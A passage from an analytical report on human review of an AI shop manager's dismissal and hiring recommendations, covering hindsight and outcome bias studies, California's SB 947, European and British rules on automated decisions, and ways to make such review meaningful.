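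A bad recommendation to dismiss someone is harder to catch because what it leaves out is less obvious. Nobody expects a recommendation to dismiss a persistently late employee to mention that a colleague was also late, or to include the explanation the employee never got a chance to give. The disputed written warning is an exception, because if Andon Labs had required a copy before any dismissal, its absence would have been as obvious as the missing reference. But no single document can show whether the penalty was too severe.

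The two decisions also had different defaults. Without a reference, the applicant did not get the job, so an unanswered question stopped the hire. The company's policy was to step in only against illegal or unethical decisions, so a dismissal would have gone ahead even if a question about it was unanswered.

The reviewers may not have caught a mistake. A strict reference rule also rejects good applicants whose former managers don't return calls, and this applicant may have been one of them. The refusal is good evidence that the rule worked as intended, but weaker evidence that anyone at Andon Labs could have recognised a bad hire without it.

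The company also had reasons to watch for this kind of error. It had just lost an employee after months of Luna's leniency, and Luna was being lenient again. Refusing a stranger had little downside, whereas rejecting the dismissal would have meant keeping someone whose fit the company had already questioned. In both cases, people at Andon Labs pushed Luna towards the harsher outcome for the worker, from a warning to dismissal and from a job offer to a refusal. So they could catch a personnel decision they considered too lenient. But an unfairly dismissed employee would need them to soften a decision that was too harsh, and no published account describes them doing that.

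## Can a sound decision be told apart from one that only looks right afterwards?

Nobody has reported a bad outcome from either of Andon Labs' decisions, to dismiss one worker and to refuse to hire another, so both are easy to approve of now. But a good outcome doesn't make a decision sound, and people who know the outcome find it hard to judge the decision separately.

People who judge a decision after learning its outcome tend to make two mistakes. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think the outcome was more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Suppose a shop manager hires someone who later steals from the till. Insisting that the manager should have seen it coming, when there was little to see, is hindsight bias. If someone accepts that nobody could have predicted the theft but still thinks less of the manager for the hire,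 that is outcome bias.

### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports the founding experiments. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes, and one group estimated how likely each was. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that gave one outcome as the true one. The outcome was different for each group, so three of the four read something false.

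In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Those who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but the gap was still 9.2 points.

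The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British won gave a lot of weight to British officers having learned caution after some sharp defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas won gave it less. An employee's file is full of facts like this. A disputed snack purchase may look trivial at the time but like an early warning once the employee has lost the job.

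Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure is dated 2024, but the two entries may describe a single study, since both concern depressive symptoms and report their results in almost the same words.

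Hindsight bias is probably real but modest in any one judgement. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size of 0.39. With an effect that size, someone who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories, which resemble a personnel file, than for general-knowledge questions.

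### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told participants the odds to isolate outcome bias. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose physician decided on a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from age 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

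Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had faced the same 8% risk in both cases. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, but their earlier ratings showed the bias.

That result came from only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated it in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version of the heart case. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most thought the outcome *should* count, so some may have understood a "correct" decision to mean one that worked. But the 44 who thought it should not count showed the bias too.

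Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people would have gone ahead with the operation. On a five-point scale, the average answer was 4.04 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. The difference is small and the researchers had not planned the analysis, but it suggests that people who know a dismissal went smoothly may be readier to believe that any manager would have made it.

People who assess others professionally show the same bias. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions out of ten, where 5 was a failing mark. The same decisions averaged 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Most of the supervisors' comments were about how the trainee had reached the decision, so a trainee who read them might not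 have realized that the patient's outcome had affected the score.

Luck can also change how far people trust someone with the next decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants imagined a fellow student drawing cards for both of them, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. The student could choose between a deck that was half red and one whose mix of colors was unknown, and drew first from the unknown deck, then from the half-red one. When both draws won, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose again, and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

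Yet the student who lost had played better, because a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to abandon it and a red card is a reason to stay. An employer could likewise mistake an AI manager's lucky run for good judgment and stop reviewing its decisions.

### What people know before and after

A reviewer who examines a dismissal before it takes effect can't know how it will turn out, so neither bias can distort their judgment. But they do know the agent's recommendation and its case against the employee, and may anchor on that recommendation. People who assess the review later, such as a tribunal, a journalist or the company's managers, know what the reviewer knew and also what happened next.

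These distortions need different remedies. A reviewer with no hindsight can approve an unfair dismissal because the file is one-sided. A later assessor with a complete and balanced file can still condemn a sound dismissal because the employee sued. Better records can help the reviewer, but they won't stop the lawsuit from swaying the assessor. Hiding the lawsuit from the assessor might, but the reviewer has already decided by then.

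The division isn't exact, because a reviewer also looks back on earlier events. When people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation, they already knew that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Knowing this could make the employee seem more hopeless, and Luna's early leniency more foolish, than they would have seemed after the third late arrival.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects later judgments of whether somebody took enough care. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. In winter, ice and debris might get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth paying for only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

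One group of students acted as a planning committee, deciding before any flood whether to hire the operator, and only 24% wanted to. The other students acted as jurors after a flood. They heard almost the same evidence and were told to consider only what the city could have known beforehand, but 57% found the city responsible for not hiring an operator, the choice most of the first group had made.

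Unlike real juries, these students didn't deliberate, and a trial may lead people to think about blame in a way that a committee meeting doesn't. Kamin and Rachlinski also consider that the committee may have been the group that got it wrong, because people may underestimate the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A reviewer could likewise underestimate the risk in a dismissal that nobody has contested yet.

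### How much an outcome can show

Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. But an outcome is often weaker evidence about the decision than it seems.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 dismissals are sound. Suppose also that 80% of the sound ones turn out well, as do 60% of the unsound ones, since many people who lose a job unfairly leave quietly and the shop finds somebody else. Then 400 sound dismissals and 300 unsound ones turn out well, so a dismissal that turned out well has a 57% chance (400 in 700) of being sound, only slightly higher than the 50% chance before the outcome was known. Of the 300 that turned out badly, 100 are sound, so the chance falls to 33%.

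A bad outcome is more informative here because it is rarer, but it still may not justify condemning the decision. If 90% of an agent's dismissals are sound, a good outcome raises the chance that a particular dismissal was sound to 92%, and a bad outcome lowers it only to 82%.

It takes a long record of outcomes to tell how sound an agent's decisions are. With the same rates, an agent whose decisions are 90% sound would have good outcomes 78% of the time, and one whose decisions are 70% sound would have them 74% of the time. An employer would need several hundred dismissals to tell reliably which of the two it had, and Andon Labs has one.

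### The outcome nobody sees

The calculation also assumes that someone can tell whether a dismissal turned out well, which would require knowing how the employee would have done if they had stayed.

Andon Labs chose dismissal over Luna's two-week improvement plan, so it gave up the chance to find out whether the employee would have started coming on time. A punctual replacement wouldn't show this either, because the right comparison is with the same employee after a clear warning. The employee's record in a later job might offer a hint, but the hours, the journey and the boss would be different.

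This makes harsh mistakes much harder to see than lenient ones. Suppose an agent wants to dismiss 100 employees, 40 of whom would improve after a final warning. An employer who warns all 100 will see 60 of them fail and may regret having been soft. An employer who dismisses them all will see no failures, even though 40 people lost jobs they could have kept. Managers who learn from such experience will learn mostly about the downsides of leniency. This may be one reason people at Andon Labs pushed Luna towards the harsher choice both times, though they had others.

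Baron and Hershey's experiments with gambles suggest how people judge a decision when they also learn what the alternative would have produced. In one, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his decision at 15.1, on a scale from −30 to 30, when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. Across all the gambles, the result of the option not taken affected the ratings about half as much as the result of the option taken.

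People would probably think worse of a dismissal if they could see that the employee would have flourished after a warning instead. That could be unfair to a reviewer who had no way to predict it. But nobody sees what a warning would have led to, so nobody can make even a fair criticism on that basis. Baron and Hershey make a similar point about medicine, where the outcome of the treatment not given is usually unknown.

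### Whether a human boss would have acted sooner

"We saw that a human boss would probably fire them much sooner," Petersson said, according to The Next Web. No human boss was managing the shop, so this is a judgement about what one would have done, not something anyone saw. Petersson also already knew about all 17 late arrivals, while a manager deciding after the third would have known about only three.

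Petersson may still be right. By the tenth late arrival, anyone reading the attendance log would have noticed a pattern without hindsight, and Luna's own rule required a written warning after three. But the human bosses closest to the case, the people at Andon Labs, let the lateness continue for months. Their inaction is poor evidence about ordinary managers, because they wanted to see what Luna would do and may not have been following attendance, though it at least shows how people acted before they knew the outcome.

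Better evidence would also date from before the dismissal. A note from May in which someone at the company said they would already have fired the employee would count for much more than a recollection in August. Personnel records from similar shops would help too, if they showed how many late arrivals other managers put up with before dismissing someone.

If no such records exist, Andon Labs could still imitate Fischhoff's first group by giving experienced shop managers the file as it stood after three, six and ten late arrivals, without revealing the ending, and asking what they would do next. If most chose dismissal by the sixth, that would support Petersson's claim. If most chose a written warning, a human boss would have acted sooner, but in a way that might have saved the employee's job. Andon Labs' replays with other AI models don't settle this, because they tested whether a model would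 dismiss the employee, not how early.

### Which remedies work

Warning people about hindsight bias is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't seem to work. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own look back at the field, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies in which asking people to try harder, or rewarding them for unbiased answers, also failed to reduce the bias.

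The evidence on considering the opposite result is more encouraging but inconsistent. In this exercise, assessors think about how events could have gone differently. The judge asked half of Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors to imagine all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all. This made no real difference, as 56% of them found the city responsible, compared with 58% of the other jurors. The researchers suspect the jurors never did the exercise, because participants in the studies where it worked had to state their reasons or list supporting facts.

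Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues report in *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes* that several researchers have neutralised hindsight bias by prompting people to consider other outcomes. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, considering any plausible alternative seems to help as much as considering the opposite outcome, but there is little evidence that the technique improves clinical reasoning. In Guilbault and colleagues' analysis, hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. That result averages many kinds of attempt, so ineffective techniques could have masked an effective one.

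Even when the exercise changes people's answers, it may not make them more accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who consider two possibilities may choose an answer midway between them. That helps if the right answer is near the middle, but a juror who first thinks the flood had a 15% chance and then moves towards 50% ends up further from what the planning committee thought.

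Written predictions are useful because they replace unreliable memories. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Afterwards, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people's memories of their expectations shifted in a similar way, even though the same people rated the outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards. So people can honestly describe an outcome as a surprise and still misremember what they had predicted.

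A record made at the time prevents that, but it doesn't remove outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's study had the exact odds in front of them and still rated the physician lower when the patient died. Written predictions are also limited, because no one sees what the rejected option would have led to. A reviewer who writes "this employee will be late again after a final warning" can check the prediction only by giving the warning. A reviewer who approves the dismissal can test only other predictions, such as that the employee won't dispute the number of late arrivals.

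Hiding the outcome from assessors deals with both biases, since nobody can be swayed by a result they don't know. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they learn what happened. They think this may be the only complete cure but is very impractical, because jurors can guess from the fact that there is a trial that an accident happened.

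An employer that audits its own decisions has an easier task. It can give the auditor each file as it stood on the day of the decision, and mix dismissals that led to complaints with others that didn't. A more detailed file wouldn't be a good substitute. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, a study of physicians who judged emergency cases, suggests without testing it that extra detail may increase hindsight bias, because people who know the outcome can search the record for signs of it.

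Hiding outcomes can hide real evidence. If several dismissed employees turn out to have been following an old rota, somebody needs to reopen their cases. An employer can use outcomes to choose which files to examine and still keep them from the person who judges each file. But Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. An employer that opens only the files that ended in a complaint will never examine the unfair dismissal of someone who left without complaining, so it should also pick some files at random.

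## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

When people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation in the summer of 2026, California had no rule in force on how a person must check an AI's advice to fire someone. Two rules take effect in 2027. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July. A separate regulation, with its own test of human review, applies from 1 January to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) write in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other American state forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss people.

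### What SB 947 requires

The act covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. An agent that recommends a dismissal fits this definition. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines "output" broadly enough to include any information or conclusion the system generates, so Luna's list of complaints would count as well as its verdict.

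An employer's duties depend on how much it relies on the system. It may not rely *solely* on the system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies *primarily* on the output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the output is only one consideration among several, the employer need not corroborate it or tell the employee about it.

The act doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". Presumably an employer relies solely on a system when nobody exercises any judgement about the case, and primarily when the output is the main reason for the decision. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, complained to the bill's author that the bill gave employers no way to tell when reliance becomes primary.

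Luna's case shows how awkward this distinction can be. Staff at Andon Labs prompted Luna to reconsider the employee and supplied a fact that changed its recommendation. Had the act applied, the company could have argued that it relied mainly on its staff's judgement and so owed the employee no corroboration. The staff's influence on Luna made the review a weaker safeguard, and it would also have helped the company avoid having to do a review.

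The burden of proof makes that argument harder to win. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The word "deactivation" seems to be left over from an earlier version of the bill. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced "disciplinary, termination, or deactivation" with "disciplinary or termination", but they didn't update this clause. An employer might therefore argue that the burden doesn't shift for a dismissal without a disciplinary element, such as a redundancy, though a dismissal for lateness is plainly disciplinary.

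To corroborate a decision, the reviewer may use the data that the system used or other relevant information. The act lists managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples of other information. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager "will need to review" these materials. The act provides only that the information "may include" them, so an employer who followed the firm's advice would do more than the law requires.

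Since the system's own data is enough, a reviewer could check Luna's count of late arrivals against the same attendance log Luna used. That would catch a miscount or an invented incident, which is useful with language models, but not an error in the log itself, such as a late arrival measured against a rota the employee never received.

If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision. The rule doesn't forbid the dismissal itself. Because most employment in California is at will, the employer can set the agent's recommendation aside and dismiss the same person for another lawful reason or for no reason.

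The employee learns of all this only when they receive the decision. At that point the employer must send a separate notice, in plain language, stating that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The notice must also name a contact and explain that retaliation is illegal. It need not give reasons for the dismissal, identify the reviewer or list the evidence they used, so the employee can't tell from it how thorough the review was. The employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data, but the act gives them no right to reply before the decision or to appeal afterwards.

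Employees cannot sue under the act either, because legislators removed a provision that would have let them. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in just over a year. If a California warehouse did the same and nobody corroborated any of the dismissals, the penalties would come to $150,000, at one violation per dismissal. A large company could treat that as a running cost. The officials can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, so the total could be much higher, but only if they take up the case.

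### Accurate records and an unfair dismissal

Suppose an AI agent manages a shop in California in 2028. It recommends dismissing a shop assistant who has been late nine times in two months. The handbook allows dismissal for that after a written warning, which she received. The agent leaves out that a colleague was late eleven times and kept his job, and that she had asked for a later shift because her bus route had changed. The human reviewer compares the nine entries with the door log, finds that they match, opens the warning and approves the dismissal.

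The reviewer has probably done enough, because corroborating something usually means confirming it with evidence, and the evidence confirms everything in the agent's account. The dismissal could still be unfair, because nobody has considered the colleague or the bus.

A lawyer for the assistant could make two arguments from the act's text. The act requires a human to corroborate "the decision", and a decision to dismiss includes a judgement that nine late arrivals deserve dismissal, which a door log can't confirm. The employer must also discard an output that the reviewer finds "incomplete, or misleading", and a recommendation that omits a colleague with a worse record is arguably both. But the act doesn't require the reviewer to look for omissions, so a reviewer who never opens the colleague's file won't notice this one.

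The bill's history also favours the employer. In June 2026 the draft required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation into the decision", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The legislature replaced that requirement with corroboration and expressly allowed the reviewer to use the system's own data. A court could reasonably infer that legislators meant to require less of the reviewer.

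The rest of Californian law doesn't supply a test of whether dismissal was right either, since an at-will employer can generally dismiss a person for a poor reason. By contrast, a British tribunal would consider whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses, and an arbitrator under an American union contract would look for just cause. If SB 947 required the reviewer to decide whether dismissal was right, an employee would have more protection from an AI's bad judgement than from a human manager's. That might be justified, since one agent can repeat a bad judgement in thousands of workplaces, but it would be a large change to base on the word "corroborate".

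The act would do more for a dispute about facts, such as whether Luna's employee had received a written warning, because the reviewer could check the personnel file. But Luna's information about the warnings came from a staff member's message, which was part of the data it used to produce its recommendation. Read literally, the act would let the reviewer confirm the warnings by rereading that message. The Labor Commissioner could well reject this reading, because repeating a claim does not corroborate it, but no official or court has yet interpreted the provision.

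### What SB 7 would have changed

SB 947 is the second attempt at this law. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, on 13 October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and its rule against using customer ratings as the main input. The table compares the enrolled text in the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025) with the two versions of SB 947.

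| Version | What the reviewer must do | If the reviewer finds the output wrong | What the employee receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | Review the output, then compile and review any other relevant information | No rule | Notice 30 days before the system's first use; a copy of 12 months of their data on request |
| SB 947, June 2026 draft | Investigate independently | The employer may not use it | Notice with the decision; on request, their data, the output and the supporting evidence |
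| SB 947 as signed | Corroborate the decision, with the system's own data if the employer wishes | The employer may not use it | Notice with the decision; a description of their data on request |

SB 7 would have required the reviewer of the nine late arrivals to look beyond the agent's account, where they might have found the request for a later shift. But it had no rule against using an output that the reviewer had found to be wrong. SB 947 adds that rule but requires the reviewer to look at less. The loss of advance notice also matters, because an employee who knows from the start that software is counting late arrivals can dispute a wrong rota in the first week, while memories are fresh.

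The privacy regulation is closer to SB 7 on this point. As the Business Software Alliance describes it, a human is involved in a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who checked only the door log might therefore comply with SB 947 but fail this test.

If the reviewer doesn't meet these requirements, the law treats the decision as automated. The business must then have given notice before using the system, and must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who considers what they submit. In such an appeal, the assistant could mention her bus. But most small shops fall outside the privacy act and would owe her only what SB 947 requires.

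### What unions and employers think of it

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored SB 947, declared victory when Newsom signed it. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, called the package of bills a way "to ensure human control over this technology". Supporters wrote to the Assembly committee that, in a 2025 survey by the careers site ResumeBuilder, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. That would be 12% of all the managers surveyed. If the figure is roughly right, the ban on sole reliance would change what many employers do, even if they only went from no review to a weak one.

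Business groups have mostly objected to the cost. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill over compliance costs and penalties. In June a coalition that included the Chamber predicted costly litigation for "even the smallest of employers" and warned that the bill would discourage tools that can reduce bias. The objection about litigation was stronger before legislators removed employees' right to sue. The objection about bias has some force, since people also discriminate, but SB 947 lets an employer keep using a fairer tool as long as a person corroborates its recommendations.

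The software industry's complaint about overlapping rules is more persuasive. One dismissal could fall under SB 947, the privacy regulation and California's anti-discrimination rules for automated systems, each with its own definitions. The Business Software Alliance also points out that the privacy regulator considered a test based on reliance but chose one based on human involvement, although commenters warned that employers could escape that test through nominal review. The Alliance's concern that "primarily" is undefined is reasonable, since cautious employers may corroborate everything to be safe, but the same vagueness may also help careless employers justify doing less.

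Legislators also narrowed whom the bill protects. The June draft covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts, while the final act covers only employees. California generally treats app-based drivers as contractors, so a driver who loses access to Uber would probably have no claim under the act. In Europe, drivers who had lost access to Uber brought one of the most important cases on human review.

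### How European courts treat a token review

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a dismissal. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

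An employer could try to avoid this by adding a person who clicks "approve". Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems detected what it regarded as fraud. It argued that employees on a specialist risk team had examined the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the employees' part to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not heard the drivers before deactivating their accounts, and they were entitled to an explanation of how the company had reached its decisions.

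In Amsterdam, the employer had to show that its reviewers did something of substance, not just that a human was present. The ruling concerned transparency and the status of the decision under the GDPR. It didn't establish whether the drivers had committed fraud, and a thorough reviewer could have reached the same result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores to predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost every case.

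By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to dismiss could count as the decision if managers nearly always follow it, whatever the reviewer does afterwards. But the judges worried that the borrower would otherwise have no remedy, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency hadn't refused the loan. An employer that runs its own agent can't use either excuse, so the extended definition may be unnecessary. A high approval rate may also just mean that the agent is usually right.

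Whether Article 22 applied to the assistant with nine late arrivals would depend on what the reviewer did. If the reviewer only matched entries to a door log, a court might call the review symbolic. The employer would then need one of the article's exceptions and would usually have to let her contest the result. If the reviewer made a real decision, Article 22 would no longer apply, and national employment law would determine whether the dismissal was fair. European countries generally require a valid reason for dismissing someone, so the question that Californian law leaves out, whether the employer had a good enough reason, would usually come up there.

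### Two newer European laws

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets stricter rules for decisions about people who find work through apps. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans, summarises the directive as ensuring that humans take or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions. Article 10 requires a human to take, not just review, the most serious decisions, which are those to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

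A directive binds governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write this one into national law. In August, Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The main provisions of the Czech draft were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. According to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), Germany was still drafting its law in May and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work. Where a government is late, a driver generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, though the GDPR still applies.

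The EU's AI Act classes AI that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The employer must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

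These requirements concern what a reviewer is able to do. An employer could meet them with a well-designed override button and a trained reviewer who never has reason, or time, to press it. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since experiments have found that training and instructions don't prevent it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that the act lists by their use, including those for managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

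If Mona, the AI manager of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, recommended dismissing a barista tomorrow, the GDPR and Swedish employment law would apply. The AI Act's oversight rules would not apply for another year. The Platform Work Directive would probably never apply, because the café is not a platform that sends workers to customers.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In applying this test, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their performance at work. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

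The new law also reduced the consequences of failing the test. Organisations may now make most of their significant decisions by automated means if they inform the person affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. An employer whose review process is too weak to pass therefore has to provide these safeguards, but it no longer has to find an exception first. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

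The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, describes genuine review in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the act. Reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, consider all the available input data, and take additional factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. "Additional factors" could include the bus route and the colleague's record, so the guidance as written demands more than SB 947 does. But guidance isn't law, and a regulator may never see the file of a shop assistant who doesn't complain.

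### Responsibility without control

Each of these laws has to deal with what Ben Wagner called *quasi-automation* in his 2019 paper *Liable, but Not in Control?*. He defined it, in a passage SmarterArticles quotes, as including humans "as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise automated system. Adding a human in this way may mean that rules written for fully automated decisions no longer apply, although the decision has barely changed.

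In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system at its Baltimore warehouse generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. Both statements could be true if supervisors rarely used that power. Such a system would satisfy a rule that requires only that a human be able to step in, but it might not satisfy the approach the Amsterdam court took to Uber.

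Also in 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The operator shields the system from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. One of her cases was the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where public attention fell more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared to fly by hand.

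A personnel officer who approves an agent's dismissals could be in a similar position. Other people chose the agent, decided what data it would see and set the number of cases to review each day, but the officer's name is on the approval when a dismissal turns out to be wrong. Even a reviewer with full legal authority to refuse may have little control if refusing takes an hour and approving takes a minute.

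SmarterArticles argues that SB 947 makes the reviewer "the legal author" of a decision that others shaped. This overstates the reviewer's liability, because the act's penalties fall on the employer. The reviewer is more likely to be blamed inside the company, where a manager can discipline them for missing a fault and leave the agent and the workload unchanged. They may also be blamed in public, where an employer can answer criticism of its AI by pointing out that a person approved the decision.

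Reviewers can also be blamed for rejecting too many recommendations, if managers start to see them as an obstacle. The Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for overriding those systems. SB 947 protects employees who assert their own rights under the act or help an investigation, but it does not expressly protect a reviewer who only refuses to corroborate a recommendation.

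## What would make the review a real check?

Even if an employer gives a reviewer all the authority the law requires, the reviewer may still approve decisions without properly checking them, because authority doesn't determine what the reviewer reads first or whom they speak to. In a stronger review, someone who did not prompt the decision would read the raw record, write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's verdict, compare similar cases and hear from the affected person. The reviewer would have real authority to refuse, and the affected person could appeal if the decision went ahead.

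### Before the reviewer sees the verdict

People at Andon Labs asked Luna to reconsider the employee, and people at the same company then reviewed its answer, so the review may not have added a second judgement. An independent reviewer would fix that. In its *Human review* guidance, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells organisations to make reviewers independent and to reflect this in reporting lines and job descriptions.

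Small firms have the hardest time finding an independent reviewer. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile by one of the company's investors, lists a team of ten, and in a group that size most people will have heard about a troublesome employee. The company could pay an outside personnel consultant for a few hours or swap reviews with another small business. But an outsider knows the shop less well and may therefore defer to the agent.

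The reviewer should start with the raw record, because the agent's summary may leave things out. In a lateness case, that record includes the door log, the rota as staff saw it, the agent's messages to the employee and the employer's messages to the agent. Reviewing this record goes further than corroboration under SB 947, which can rely on the system's own data.

A reviewer with access to the record may still not read it, so the review needs a task that is impossible without reading, such as entering the date of each late arrival and each warning on a form. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who could read every applicant's answers but concentrated on those the software had marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO saw signs of this at many employers.

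Some evidence supports splitting the work into factual questions like these. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When people saw the model's leading answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right but did not meaningfully improve on those it had got wrong. This pattern did not appear when they answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. Splitting the work this way takes time, perhaps an hour to check 17 late arrivals against a rota.

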